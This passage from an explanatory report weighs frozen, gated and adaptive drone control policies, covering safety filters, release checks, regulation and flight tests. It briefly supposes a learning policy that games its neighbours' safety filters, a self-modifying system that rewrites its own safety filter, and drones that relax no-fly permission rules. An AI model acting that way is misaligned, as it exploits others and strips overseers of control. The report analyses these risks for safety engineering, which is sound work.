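Even compatible limits can bring the fleet to a standstill. If two drones meet in a narrow corridor between the line and the trees, the nearest safe command for both may be to stop, and they hover there until their batteries run low. The barrier condition doesn't prevent this *deadlock*, because it only keeps h from going negative. A right-of-way rule would get two drones moving again, but a ring of drones, each waiting for the next, is harder to foresee. If the update rule rewards quick inspections, one drone might also learn to fly straight at its neighbours, since their filters always move them out of the way. The drones wouldn't collide, but the others would get less done.

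A fallback action that is safe for one drone may be disastrous for a swarm. In July 2023 an operator launched 500 light-show drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 ended up in the water, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025). The wind exceeded the manufacturer's limit of 8 m/s soon after launch and was more than twice that limit over the show area. Because the drones followed programmed routes and did not learn, the accident is evidence about fallbacks but not about self-modification.

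Those drones flew as little as 1.5 m apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another. Each could hold its position, return to the launch site or land where it was, all reasonable responses for a single aircraft. But the wind was stopping them from holding position, and landing immediately would have put them in the harbour. According to the ATSB, ordering the whole swarm to return was likely to cause multiple collisions. The pilot ordered a hold, and about a minute later the control station had lost its connection to almost 400 drones, some of them holding, some returning and others landing. Each fallback relied on the rest of the swarm flying normally, which is not the case when a gust hits every drone at once.

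### A fail-operational swarm on paper

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit et al., 2026), published in August 2026 by engineers at Mälardalen University in Sweden, describes a design that addresses several of these problems. Each drone has a safety monitor on separate hardware with its own wiring, so that a crash or a flood of messages in the swarm software cannot block it. A "fail-operational" drone keeps flying after a fault, and where possible keeps working, instead of shutting down. The engineers assign the monitor to assurance level B, the flight controls to level C and the unpredictable swarm software to level D.

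The monitor grades navigation, propulsion and communication as nominal, degraded or failed, and each bad grade triggers a fixed response. The drone caps its speed if a motor does not follow commands, lands if satellite positioning is poor, and returns to base if it loses its link. It also broadcasts its grades, so healthy neighbours can take over work that a damaged drone can't do. The broadcasts give them the information missing in the head-on example, although two drones closing at 20 m/s get 4 m nearer in the 0.2 s the design allows for detecting and broadcasting a fault. When all the drones have to return together, each uses its own height band. That could work for a small swarm, but 50 drones under the Melbourne operator's approved ceiling of 120 m would have only 2.4 m each.

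A drone with a failed motor has little time to recover. Giacomossi and colleagues assume that it can't recover once it tips beyond 30 degrees (0.524 rad), which they say takes between 80 and 150 ms, so they allow 100 ms to detect the fault and respond. But their sample values (60 N of uneven thrust on a 0.5 m arm, with a moment of inertia of 0.25 kg·m²) give an angular acceleration of 120 rad/s² and a time limit of √(2 × 0.524/120) = 0.093 s, which is 7 ms less than they allow.

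They then use a Markov model, which treats a drone as moving between a few states at fixed average rates. The states are normal flight, a contained fault and an uncontrolled crash. The crash rate is approximately

λ_haz ≈ λ_FC(1 − C) + λ_mon

λ_FC is the rate at which the flight computer produces dangerous errors, which they assume to be 10^-4 per hour. C is the monitor's *coverage*, the share of those errors that it catches, and λ_mon is the rate at which the monitor itself fails undetected, assumed to be 10^-8. To stay below 10^-7 crashes per flight hour,

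10^-4(1 − C) + 10^-8 < 10^-7, so C > 0.9991

The monitor may therefore miss at most 9 of every 10,000 errors. The first four rows of the table give the coverage that Giacomossi and colleagues calculate for different error rates, and the last row applies their formula to a much less reliable controller. The right-hand column applies the 95% confidence rule from the previous section to tests in which engineers inject a fault.

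| Dangerous errors per flight hour | Coverage needed for 10^-7 crashes per hour | Injected faults to catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 0.91 | about 30 |
| 10^-5 | 0.991 | 330 |
| 10^-4 | 0.9991 | 3,300 |
| 10^-3 | 0.99991 | 33,000 |
| 1 | 0.99999991 | 33 million |

The third row is the strongest argument for this approach, because injecting 3,300 faults on a test bench is feasible, unlike flying 30 million hours. But that row describes a flight computer built to aviation standards, and the policy behind a filter could produce dangerous commands far more often. At one an hour, the filter would need tens of millions of tests. A mathematical proof about the filter can replace most of them, but only while the drone behaves like the model in the proof. If a learning policy comes to rely on its filter and produces ten times as many dangerous commands, the filter must miss a tenth as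 large a share of them to keep the same level of safety.

The model covers a single drone's crash but not collisions between drones. For collisions, Giacomossi and colleagues set a stricter target of 10^-9 and draw a fault tree without numbers, but they compare their estimate of the collision risk from corrupted swarm commands with 10^-7. The calculation assumes that the monitor and the mission computer fail independently, and they acknowledge that a shared power supply could break that assumption. They have not built or flown the hardware, and they describe the work as a conceptual framework. The extra equipment limits the design to drones of more than about 10 kg, while the Melbourne drones weighed 725 g.

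### Limits that software cannot rewrite

If a system can rewrite its own code, it might also rewrite its safety filter. In *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) propose building a final safeguard from analogue circuits between the flight controller and the motors. Some circuits cap thrust and how fast it may rise, others react to excessive tilt or a nearby obstacle, and any one of them can intervene alone. Because the circuits' components set the thresholds, neither a software update nor a hacker with only a radio link could change them.

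However, a simple circuit can enforce only a simple limit. A drone flying at 10 m/s has to react 15 m from a tower, but at 2 m/s it needs only 3.8 m. A proximity trip fixed at 15 m would keep the drone too far away to inspect anything, while one fixed at 3.8 m would not stop a fast drone in time. Analogue limits therefore suit quantities such as tilt and thrust better than they suit separation, unless the circuit also measures speed.

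A companion paper, *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026), extends the idea to coordination. Programmable chips would release a joint action only if the required messages arrived within a set time and, where necessary, a person had authorised it. This might stop a swarm from acting on stale information. The paper presents no complete prototype and no measurements, and how to reconfigure the chips when drones join or leave is still an open problem. The protection also depends on who can reprogram the chips.

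A third proposal is to build the filter from a small neural network and a list of corrections to its errors. Future collision-avoidance systems for aircraft rely on tables of the best manoeuvre for each encounter. Even a much-reduced table takes up more than 2 GB, while a recent flight computer has 512 MB of memory. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center trained small neural networks to reproduce simplified tables of this kind. Their best designs were right for at least 97% of the entries. The team then tested every entry and stored the ones the network got wrong in a short list, which the system checks first. Together, the network and the list form a *safety net* that gives the correct answer at every point of the grid on which the table is based.

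Christensen and colleagues present the safety net as a route to certification, but no authority has certified it yet. Their check covers only the grid points, not the points between them. For a self-modifying policy, the main limitation is that the list records the mistakes of one specific network. If a drone changed that network's weights in flight, the list would be out of date and engineers would have to check the whole grid again. The method therefore produces a compact filter that has to stay frozen, and any learning has to happen outside it.

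### What a safe set leaves out

All these devices restrict how the drones move. Fifty drones could circle the same three towers all week, or one could photograph a hot joint and fail to report it, without leaving any safe set in this section. Engineers can enforce some inspection duties too. For example, a simple program can check whether every tower has been visited within 24 hours and send a drone to any that is overdue. But to enforce the reporting of every hot joint, a program would have to identify the hot joints, and the utility uses the learned model to do that. Runtime assurance is therefore a much better argument for letting the flight policy change than for letting the reporting policy change. Hobbs and colleagues say that it is meant to increase confidence in safety, not to replace all confidence in the main controller.

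The claim about flight is specific enough to test. Hours without a collision are weak evidence if the policy never came near a limit, so a trial should count how often the policy issued a dangerous command and how often the filter then failed. It should test the same frozen filter with many policies, including some trained to crash, since the proof is supposed to hold for all of them. It should also reduce braking and introduce gusts in mid-flight, and at some point force all 50 drones to use their fallback at once, over ground where a falling drone can't hurt anyone. The operators would also need to record deadlocks and abandoned inspections, because otherwise a filter that grounds the fleet would appear to work perfectly.

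If the filter fails equally rarely under every policy, its record carries over from one update to the next, and the utility can stop restarting its count every week. If it fails more often under some policies, perhaps because they bring the drone to the edge of the safe set in ways nobody tested, each update still needs its own evidence.

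## The case for releasing every change through a check

Supporters of gated updates would collect that evidence before each update takes effect. A system may learn from everything that happens in operation, but the result remains a *candidate* until it passes a defined check, and the operator must be able to undo any change afterwards. The utility's 50 drones would fly a frozen policy between releases, much as defenders of freezing already accept, but releases would become routine. The system would produce a new candidate, perhaps every week, and engineers would set its requirements in advance so that software could do most of the checking.

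Runtime assurance mostly leaves out the reporting policy, but a check before release can cover it too, because engineers can run each proposed version of the policy on the stored images of hot joints.

### From the flight log to the whole fleet

Suppose the utility flies 200 inspection missions a day. Each drone logs what it sensed, what it did, how the mission turned out and which version of the policy it was running. If the policy is partly random, the log must also include the probability of each action, because engineers use those probabilities to estimate how a different policy would have performed.

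A computer on the ground trains a candidate on these logs. The candidate has to be a complete package, including the planner's stored notes and inspection scripts as well as the weights. Engineers test it on logged missions and reject it if it does worse than the current version.

A candidate that passes then runs in *shadow mode*, in which it receives live sensor data and computes its outputs while the current policy keeps control. This tests the hot-joint model almost fully, because both versions grade the same images and technicians can inspect the joints on which the versions disagree, although a joint that both miss goes undetected. Shadow mode is less informative for flight. If the candidate would turn left but the current policy turns the drone right, the candidate then receives data from a flight it would not have made. Engineers may spot an absurd command this way, but they don't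 learn how the candidate copes with the results of its own commands.

The utility therefore installs the candidate on two drones first, which software engineers call a *canary release*. Two drones flying nonstop for a week log 336 hours. A candidate that causes a crash every 100 hours on average has a 3% chance of getting through that week without one. A candidate that causes a crash every 1,000 hours has a 71% chance, and the full fleet would then lose about eight drones in its first week. Adding a second week on ten drones reduces the second candidate's chance of reaching full release without a crash to 13%.

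If something goes wrong at any stage, the utility reinstalls the previous version. This *rollback* restores the policy but doesn't reverse what the candidate did in the meantime. A hot joint the candidate missed may already have failed. And if the candidate spent a week labeling sunlit hot joints as healthy, the next candidate will learn the same mistake from the logs unless engineers remove those labels.

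### Scoring a policy that has never flown

Evaluating a flight policy on old missions is harder than evaluating an image model, because the logs record only what happened under the old policy. Engineers call this problem *off-policy evaluation*. A common solution is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to missions where the old policy acted as the candidate would have, and less weight to the rest.

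Suppose the old policy makes a second thermal pass on 20% of missions and the candidate would make one on 80%. Missions with a second pass get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and those without get 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If missions score 0.9 on average with the second pass and 0.6 without it, the old policy averages 0.66. The weighted average is 0.2 × 4 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.84, which is what the candidate would average if it flew.

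Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a gate on this estimate. For a mission with score R, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weighted score is

X = R · ∏ π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

Here s_t is the state at decision t, a_t is the action the drone took, and ∏ multiplies the ratios for all the decisions in the mission. The operator chooses a minimum acceptable mean score, such as that of the current policy, and a tolerated error rate δ, such as 5%. The algorithm computes a lower bound on the candidate's true mean score that is wrong with probability at most δ. It releases the candidate only if this bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the current policy stays in place.

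The strictest of their three bounds comes from a companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015):

mean(Y) − 7c·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) − √(2s²·ln(2/δ)/n)

Y is X capped at a value c, n is the number of missions in the test, and s² is the variance of Y. The cap keeps a few very large weights from dominating the result, and the bound stays valid because capping can only lower the mean. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the scores to choose the c that should give the highest bound, then computes the bound from the rest. The other two bounds, a t-test and a bootstrap, need less data but depend on assumptions that Thomas and colleagues call typically false, though often reasonable.

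The algorithm uses one fifth of the data to choose a single candidate policy and the rest to test it. The data is split because a search through many policies will eventually find one that passes by luck. If engineers tested ten bad candidates on the same missions, each with a 5% chance of passing, and released any that passed, the chance of releasing a bad policy could be as high as 50%.

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on a small grid maze, an advertising problem with real company data, and Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. With the strict bound, the method approved an improvement on Mountain Car after 900 trials, or after 400 when the search stayed closer to the original policy. Fewer than 0.6% of its approvals there were mistaken, compared with the 5% allowed, and the team saw no mistakes in the other two problems.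 *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar rule to cars, replacing the driving policy only when the lower bound on a candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance.

### The price in missions

A drone fleet would probably need far more than 900 missions. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1, gives the number of missions needed to estimate a mean to within ε:

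n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and one-sided confidence of 95%, the check needs about 15,000 missions, or 75 days at 200 a day. This assumes that the candidate itself flies them. If engineers estimate its score from old missions with weights of up to 10, the weighted scores can range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. The check then needs a hundred times as many missions, because the number grows with the square of the range.

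| Margin in mean score | Weights | Bound | Missions | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | Hoeffding | 150 | under a day |
| 0.01 | none | Hoeffding | 15,000 | 75 days |
| 0.1 | up to 10 | Hoeffding | 15,000 | 75 days |
| 0.01 | up to 10 | Thomas and colleagues | 90,000 | 15 months |
| 0.01 | up to 10 | Hoeffding | 1.5 million | 20 years |

The fourth row assumes that the weighted scores have a variance of 1, which means the largest weights are rare. A gate can therefore approve a big improvement fairly quickly, but it takes a very long time to distinguish a small improvement from a slight decline.

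Weights of 10 are not unusual either. If the candidate is 10% likelier than the old policy to take each action in the log, the weight passes 10 after 25 decisions and reaches nearly 14,000 after 100. A controller that issues ten commands a second makes 25 decisions in 2.5 seconds. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) criticises importance sampling for its high variance and its failure on problems with long sequences of decisions. The utility could use importance sampling for a few choices per mission, such as whether to make a second pass, but the method is poorly suited to motor commands.

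The old policy must also sometimes do what the candidate would do. If it never makes a second pass, the logs contain no evidence about second passes, so the evaluation can't count any benefit the candidate gains from them. The fleet would have to try alternatives at random occasionally, which is harmless for a camera setting but riskier for the distance from a conductor.

Taking small steps is one way to keep the weights down. *Deep SPI* (2025) limits the ratio between new and old action probabilities at each update, and proves that the policy improves and converges under certain conditions, including a finite number of states and actions. But small steps add up. If each weekly update can multiply an action's probability by up to 1.1, then after a year the policy could choose an action 71% of the time that it first chose 0.5% of the time. The utility should therefore compare every candidate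 with the version that engineers originally approved, as well as with last week's.

The check's errors also add up over repeated updates. If each bad update has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The 2015 paper gave a limit of 2δ, or 10%, for any number of updates. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ for k updates. With 20 updates and a δ of 5%, the corrected limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Thomas also left open whether the formula behind the 64% holds as a limit for this algorithm, because successive tests share training data. Setting δ to 0.25% limits the total chance of error over 20 updates to 5%, and by Hoeffding's inequality this only doubles the missions needed per test.

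### What a good average can hide

All these numbers concern the mean score, which can improve even as crashes become more common. Suppose a crash scores 0, and the candidate crashes on one mission in 200 while the old policy crashed on one in 10,000. The extra crashes lower the mean by less than 0.005, and the candidate may raise it by more than that by inspecting more joints. But at 200 missions a day, the utility would go from one crash every 50 days to one every day.

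*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) estimates safety costs separately from reward, so faster inspections can't offset crashes. Before release, an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost must fall below a threshold, either a fixed limit or the cost of the last deployed policy. However, engineers still have to count rare events in a limited number of missions, so a release check for flight policies works best with a safety filter as backup.

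A more basic problem is that the logs only cover past conditions. Thomas and colleagues assume that the environment behaves the same way before and after the update, and they warn that their guarantees are only approximate if it doesn't. Yet the utility wants updates largely because conditions change. After the first snowfall, a year of older missions can show that the candidate hasn't become worse in summer, but they provide little evidence about how it performs in snow. Engineers can add simulated snow or wait for more winter flights. If they do neither, the 95% figure applies only to the conditions in the older missions.

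### Gates in law

The European Union's AI Act comes close to adopting this view. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system. A provider may still let a system keep learning in service without reassessment, as long as it determined the resulting changes at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

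Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, addresses the contaminated logs described above by requiring providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The hot-joint model creates this kind of feedback loop if technicians inspect only the joints it flags, because nobody discovers the ones it missed. The next candidate trains on these incomplete records, and the gate may also test it on them. Having technicians also inspect a random sample of unflagged joints would break the loop.

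These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the areas listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox counts critical infrastructure among those areas and gives the original deadline as 2 August 2026. Systems in service by the new date generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The regulation does not specify whether a system's changes to its own weights count as a design change.

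The hot-joint model would be high-risk only if it counts as a safety component. The Omnibus excludes software used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A failed joint can bring down a live conductor, so the model may well qualify. The flight policy falls mainly under aviation law, where the European Union requires only that new rules for AI safety components take the Act's requirements into account.

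For critical infrastructure, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the assessment without an outside body. The company selling the model would define the permitted changes and also judge whether they comply.

American medical regulators have worked out the procedure in more detail. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes it in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). When a manufacturer applies to sell a device that uses AI, it can submit a plan with three parts:

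- a description of the specific changes it intends to make
- a protocol for developing, validating and installing them, which covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. Some modifications still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance, which the FDA reissued in August 2025, is not binding, so manufacturers can propose another approach.

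According to Sidley's *New U.S. FDA Draft Guidance Outlines Path To Faster Modification* (2023), the FDA's draft recommended that each plan include a limited number of changes that manufacturers could verify, and that it state whether software or a person would install them. Such a plan could therefore allow automatic updates, provided the regulator has seen the protocol first.

The utility could write a similar plan for its hot-joint model. It might allow retraining on new images from the same type of camera, but not a different camera or a higher alarm threshold. The protocol would specify the test images, the largest acceptable share of missed joints, the size of the first release and the conditions for rollback. Such a plan suits retrained weights much better than an agent that rewrites its own code, because nobody can describe a script that the agent hasn't written yet.

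Power companies in North America already have to control changes to their most important computer systems. Under CIP-010-4, a standard set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), they must record a baseline configuration, authorise and document departures from it, and check that a change has not weakened security controls. For systems with the highest potential impact, they must also test changes before installing them, where technically feasible, and look for unrecorded changes at least every 35 days.

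The standard covers cybersecurity, and its baseline lists items such as operating systems, installed software, open network ports and security patches. A new set of weights or a note in an agent's memory doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories, so a policy could change considerably while the recorded baseline stayed the same. The utility's drones probably fall outside the standard, since it concerns equipment whose failure could affect the grid within minutes. Its engineers could still use the method by adding a fingerprint of the weights, notes and scripts to the baseline and comparing it every day.

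### When a drone can't wait

Critics object that checking a change takes days or months, while a drone that is damaged, jammed or caught in a storm has much less time. The fail-operational design from Mälardalen, for example, allows 100 ms to respond to a failed motor.

Supporters answer that the drone needs a new response within that time, but not necessarily a new policy. Engineers can prepare responses to rotor damage, lost satellite positioning and strong gusts, put each one through the gate, and install them all with a rule for switching between them. Switching, like replanning, leaves the policy unchanged. Engineers can also check a whole range of gains and let an adaptive controller move freely within it. If no prepared response fits, the drone lands or returns to base, and engineers use its data for the next candidate.

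How well this works depends on whether engineers can foresee the problem. A quadcopter has only 15 possible combinations of completely failed rotors, although partial damage is harder to list. Forecasters can usually predict a storm hours ahead, so the utility can ground its fleet, although this delays the inspection. Jamming is the hardest of the three because an opponent can choose a method that the prepared responses don't cover.

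An operator in a hurry can shorten the gate's test. If the candidate flies 600 missions, which takes three days at the utility's rate, the margin is 0.05, so the test approves only candidates that score at least 0.05 better than the current policy. The shorter test is no more likely to approve a policy with a worse average score, but it rejects many small improvements and detects even fewer rare crashes. A military unit might not have 600 safe missions to try a response to new jamming. It could skip the gate and let the update expire after one mission, but its drones would then fly an unchecked policy in the conditions for which engineers have the least data.

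## The case that a fixed policy is the greater danger

However, engineers did not test the frozen policy with a damaged rotor or under the new jamming either. People who favour adaptation think a policy that can't respond to these changes is usually more dangerous than one that can.

Those who consider a fixed policy the greater danger can point to a bomber that crashed in 1984. According to Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, its wings changed their sweep without a matching transfer of fuel. The aircraft became too unstable for its control system to handle and went out of control.

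The utility faces slower versions of this problem. Rotors wear out, ice adds weight, drones break down mid-mission, and old joints may stop looking like the ones in the training images. Feng and colleagues argue that a policy learned for one fixed body fails when the body changes. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, similarly concludes that control systems must respond to new threats that nobody specified in advance, and that such systems will need new methods of certification.

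### Making a damaged aircraft respond like a healthy one

The standard technique is *model-reference adaptive control*. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, describe a version that NASA flew on a modified F/A-18 fighter. Engineers start with a *reference model*, an equation for how the aircraft ought to respond to the pilot. For a roll rate x_m and a commanded rate r, it might be

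dx_m/dt = −4x_m + 4r

If the pilot commands 10 degrees per second, the model reaches that rate in about a second. Now suppose that damage halves the aircraft's damping, its resistance to rolling, so that the real roll rate x follows

dx/dt = −2x + 4u

where u is the command that the controller sends to the control surfaces. If the controller simply passes on the pilot's command, the aircraft settles at 20 degrees per second, twice the rate the pilot wanted. An adaptive controller adds a correction:

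u = r + θ̂x

With θ̂ = −0.5, the damaged aircraft would follow the reference model exactly. The controller doesn't know this value, but it can measure the *tracking error*, e = x_m − x, and use it to adjust θ̂:

dθ̂/dt = γ·e·x

Here γ sets the learning rate. While the aircraft rolls too fast, e and x have opposite signs, so θ̂ falls. The adjustment stops when the error reaches zero.

The controller doesn't need to diagnose the fault. The same rule responds to ice, a bent wing or a design error, as long as the effect is proportional to the roll rate. This is an advantage over prepared responses, which can cover only the faults engineers anticipated. But the fault must still roughly fit the form that θ̂ can cancel. In simulations by Hanson and colleagues where it didn't, their simplest controller kept adapting until the aircraft became unstable.

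### Simulated failures on two fighters

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used a small neural network to correct an F-15's pitch, roll and yaw commands, and updated the network's weights 80 times a second. Engineers capped each weight and set a *dead zone*, so that the network ignored errors up to slightly above those in normal flight. A separate flight-critical processor applied further limits and safety monitors, much as runtime assurance would.

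In one series of flights, the team made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, moved in response to the angle of the oncoming air. Bosworth measured the *phase margin*, the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the control loop can absorb before it becomes unstable. The last two columns show this margin as a delay in seconds, calculated by dividing it by the frequency at which he measured it.

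| Canard setting (more negative is less stable) | Phase margin, fixed controller | Phase margin, adaptive | Tolerable delay, fixed | Tolerable delay, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° | 0.24 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° | 0.24 s | 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° | 0.21 s | 0.22 s |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° | 0.15 s | 0.21 s |

With the most severe failure in the table, adaptation restored almost all of the phase margin. It improved tolerable delay by less, and with the two mildest failures the adaptive controller tolerated less delay than the fixed one. Adaptation therefore helped most when the failure was most severe, which is when its supporters want it. However, the fixed controller remained just stable even at −1.75, a setting at which NASA had not yet tried the adaptive one.

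The weights also kept changing as the pilots manoeuvred. In a later summary, Bosworth reported that turbulence and sensor noise had not harmed the learning, and that the safety system had disengaged the network only after very aggressive pilot inputs.

A second series of flights, described in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007), went less well. The left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces, was frozen in place, so pulling the stick back rolled the aircraft more than it pitched it. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and graded the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

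Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, and in one case it reduced the unwanted roll by 30%. But the second pilot rated sideways control a 7 in two of his three tests, because the aircraft tended to oscillate as he tried to correct it. Overall, the ratings did not improve consistently.

Part of the reason is that the pilots also adapted. The first pilot rated precise tracking a 5 when he flew with the failure and without the network's help. On a later day, his rating improved to a 3 with the same failure and the same fixed controller. A drone has no pilot on board to learn how the damaged aircraft flies, so an adaptive controller could be worth more there than these ratings suggest. But there is also no pilot on board to notice an oscillation and switch the controller off.

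The later F/A-18 tests used fewer adjustable parameters and had better results. *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, by Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, describes a simulated fault that made the aircraft pitch whenever the pilot tried to roll. The most complex of three adaptive controllers raised the handling from Level 2 to Level 1, the best grade. It also improved handling when a stabilator was frozen in place.

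Each addition to the controller generally improved its performance but also meant more work to verify it. This is a problem for supporters of adaptation, because the version that copes best with damage is also the hardest to certify. At the time of the tests, the FAA had not certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft.

### Learning the wind

Wind is harder to correct for than lost damping because its push on a drone depends on the drone's speed, tilt and rotor thrust in complicated ways. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the problem into two parts. They estimated the force of the wind as

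f̂ = φ(x)·â

The neural network φ represents what all winds have in common. The team at the California Institute of Technology trained it on 12 minutes of flight in six steady wind conditions, then kept its weights fixed during later flights. The coefficients â describe the current wind, and the drone updated them as it flew, using both its tracking error and the error in its force estimate.

The team then flew the drone around a figure-eight in a wind tunnel. Neural-Fly's training data included no wind above 6.1 m/s, but the test winds reached 12.1 m/s. These were the mean position errors:

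| Controller | No wind | Steady 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, slow correction | 10.8 cm | 21.6 cm | 28.2 cm |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 cm | 21.3 cm | 11.6 cm |
| INDI, fast force estimate | 6.3 cm | 10.1 cm | 10.3 cm |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 cm | 8.7 cm | 6.9 cm |

Neural-Fly was the most accurate controller throughout, but INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion), which uses no learned model, achieved most of Neural-Fly's improvement over the conventional controller in strong wind. Neural-Fly's mean error was 7.5 cm outdoors in a breeze of up to about 17 km/h (4.9 m/s).

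None of this shows that a fixed policy would crash. The conventional controller's worst mean error was 28 cm, less than a tenth of the 3 m that the utility's drones keep from any obstacle. The extra precision would matter in a tight space. In a lighter wind, Neural-Fly steered a drone 85 cm wide through gates 110 cm wide. To show that adaptation prevents accidents on a power line, someone would have to test both controllers in gusts strong enough to push one of them out of its safe set.

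### A frozen policy that can cope

More recent work complicates the argument, because engineers can train a fixed policy to handle many conditions. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that can take off after a fall from whatever position it landed in and reach a stable hover, using only lightweight onboard sensors. The policy learned this in simulation and then worked on a real drone without further training, including in wind and with extra payload. This is evidence that a policy can handle unexpected conditions without changing itself, although the work did not test rotor loss.

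*Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies motors that deliver less thrust than the controller commands. During flight, a second network estimates how the drone now behaves, and the controller uses that estimate without retraining. In simulation, the method succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 86% for earlier adaptive methods. If the estimate depends only on recent sensor readings, the same readings will always lead to the same commands, which makes this a frozen policy even though the researchers call it adaptation.

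People who would freeze the policy can accept much of the case for adaptation. They can train one policy for a wide range of conditions, test it thoroughly before release, and still let it respond to a weak motor. O'Connell and colleagues argue that such training improves average performance but leaves the policy less precise in any particular condition than a controller that adapts to it. A broadly trained policy also has to cope with faults unlike any in its training, though an adaptive controller has a similar weakness if its parameters can't represent the fault.

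### When the swarm loses a drone

A fixed policy can leave gaps in coverage when a swarm loses drones. Suppose the utility assigns ten towers to each of its 50 drones, and five drones drop out. With fixed assignments, 50 towers go uninspected. If the remaining 45 drones can redivide the work, they can cover all 500 towers by inspecting about 11 each.

In *Policy Support for Autonomous Swarms of Drones*, Cullen, Karafili and colleagues from BAE Systems, Imperial College London and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory work through a military example on paper. Two nations and some humanitarian organisations use four drones to watch seven sites during a flood. One drone picks up a distress call from a crashed aircraft and leaves to search for it, so the lead drone divides the searching drone's sites among the others. A fifth drone then joins the swarm. When rebels attack the searching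 drone and force it to land, the lead drone sends two others to continue the search.

All of this is replanning under fixed rules, so a frozen policy could do it. The harder problem is that the two replacement drones must cross a no-fly zone, and their owners have different rules for crossing it. One nation lets its drone cross in an emergency that involves people, while the other requires permission from its own base. The lead drone can plan properly only if it has both rules, but sharing them with an ally may be a security risk.

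Cullen and colleagues suggest *generative policies* to make such rules more flexible. Commanders would give every drone an initial specification, and each drone would adapt it to its own equipment, its task and the changing situation. This would help a coalition that has to form quickly, because its members would not need to write a rule for every combination of drone and emergency.

Letting drones generate rules would also let them change rules that matter for more than efficiency. Adapting search height to camera quality seems harmless, but a drone that relaxed the requirement for permission to enter a no-fly zone would be taking a decision away from its commander. A coalition could prevent this by keeping the rules about authority fixed and letting drones generate only the others. The scenario involves no flight tests, and it assumes that the lead drone survives and every message arrives.

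### Jamming in Ukraine

The military argument for self-modification rests mainly on electronic warfare, which includes jamming radio links and satellite positioning. An opponent watches what works and changes its methods, possibly faster than officials can approve a response. Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, had a 70% success rate when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, he said, the rate was 6% because Russian forces had adapted their jamming. These figures come from testimony rather than a published trial.

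Suppose each new release works for six weeks before the enemy finds a countermeasure, and engineers then need T weeks to release the next one. The drones are effective for a fraction 6/(6 + T) of the time, which is 19% if approval and engineering take half a year and 86% if they take a week. A drone that could learn a response immediately would approach 100%, but most of the improvement comes from speeding up releases, which a frozen or gated policy also allows. The Pentagon's rules on reapproving weapons could slow those releases down.

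Learning during a mission has a clearer advantage when the jamming changes within minutes and also cuts the link that would carry an update. But learning can only help if the drone has another source of information. A drone with a camera might learn to navigate by landmarks, while a shell guided only by satellite positioning can't learn to compensate for losing that signal. Training is also difficult because drones that crash under jamming often leave no flight logs, so the data from surviving drones may omit the attacks that matter most.

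Both armies in Ukraine have responded to jamming partly with new hardware, and now fly some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which leave no radio control link to jam. This is strong evidence that a design can become outdated within weeks, but because people made the change, it doesn't show that drones should rewrite their own policies.

### How little the successful systems changed
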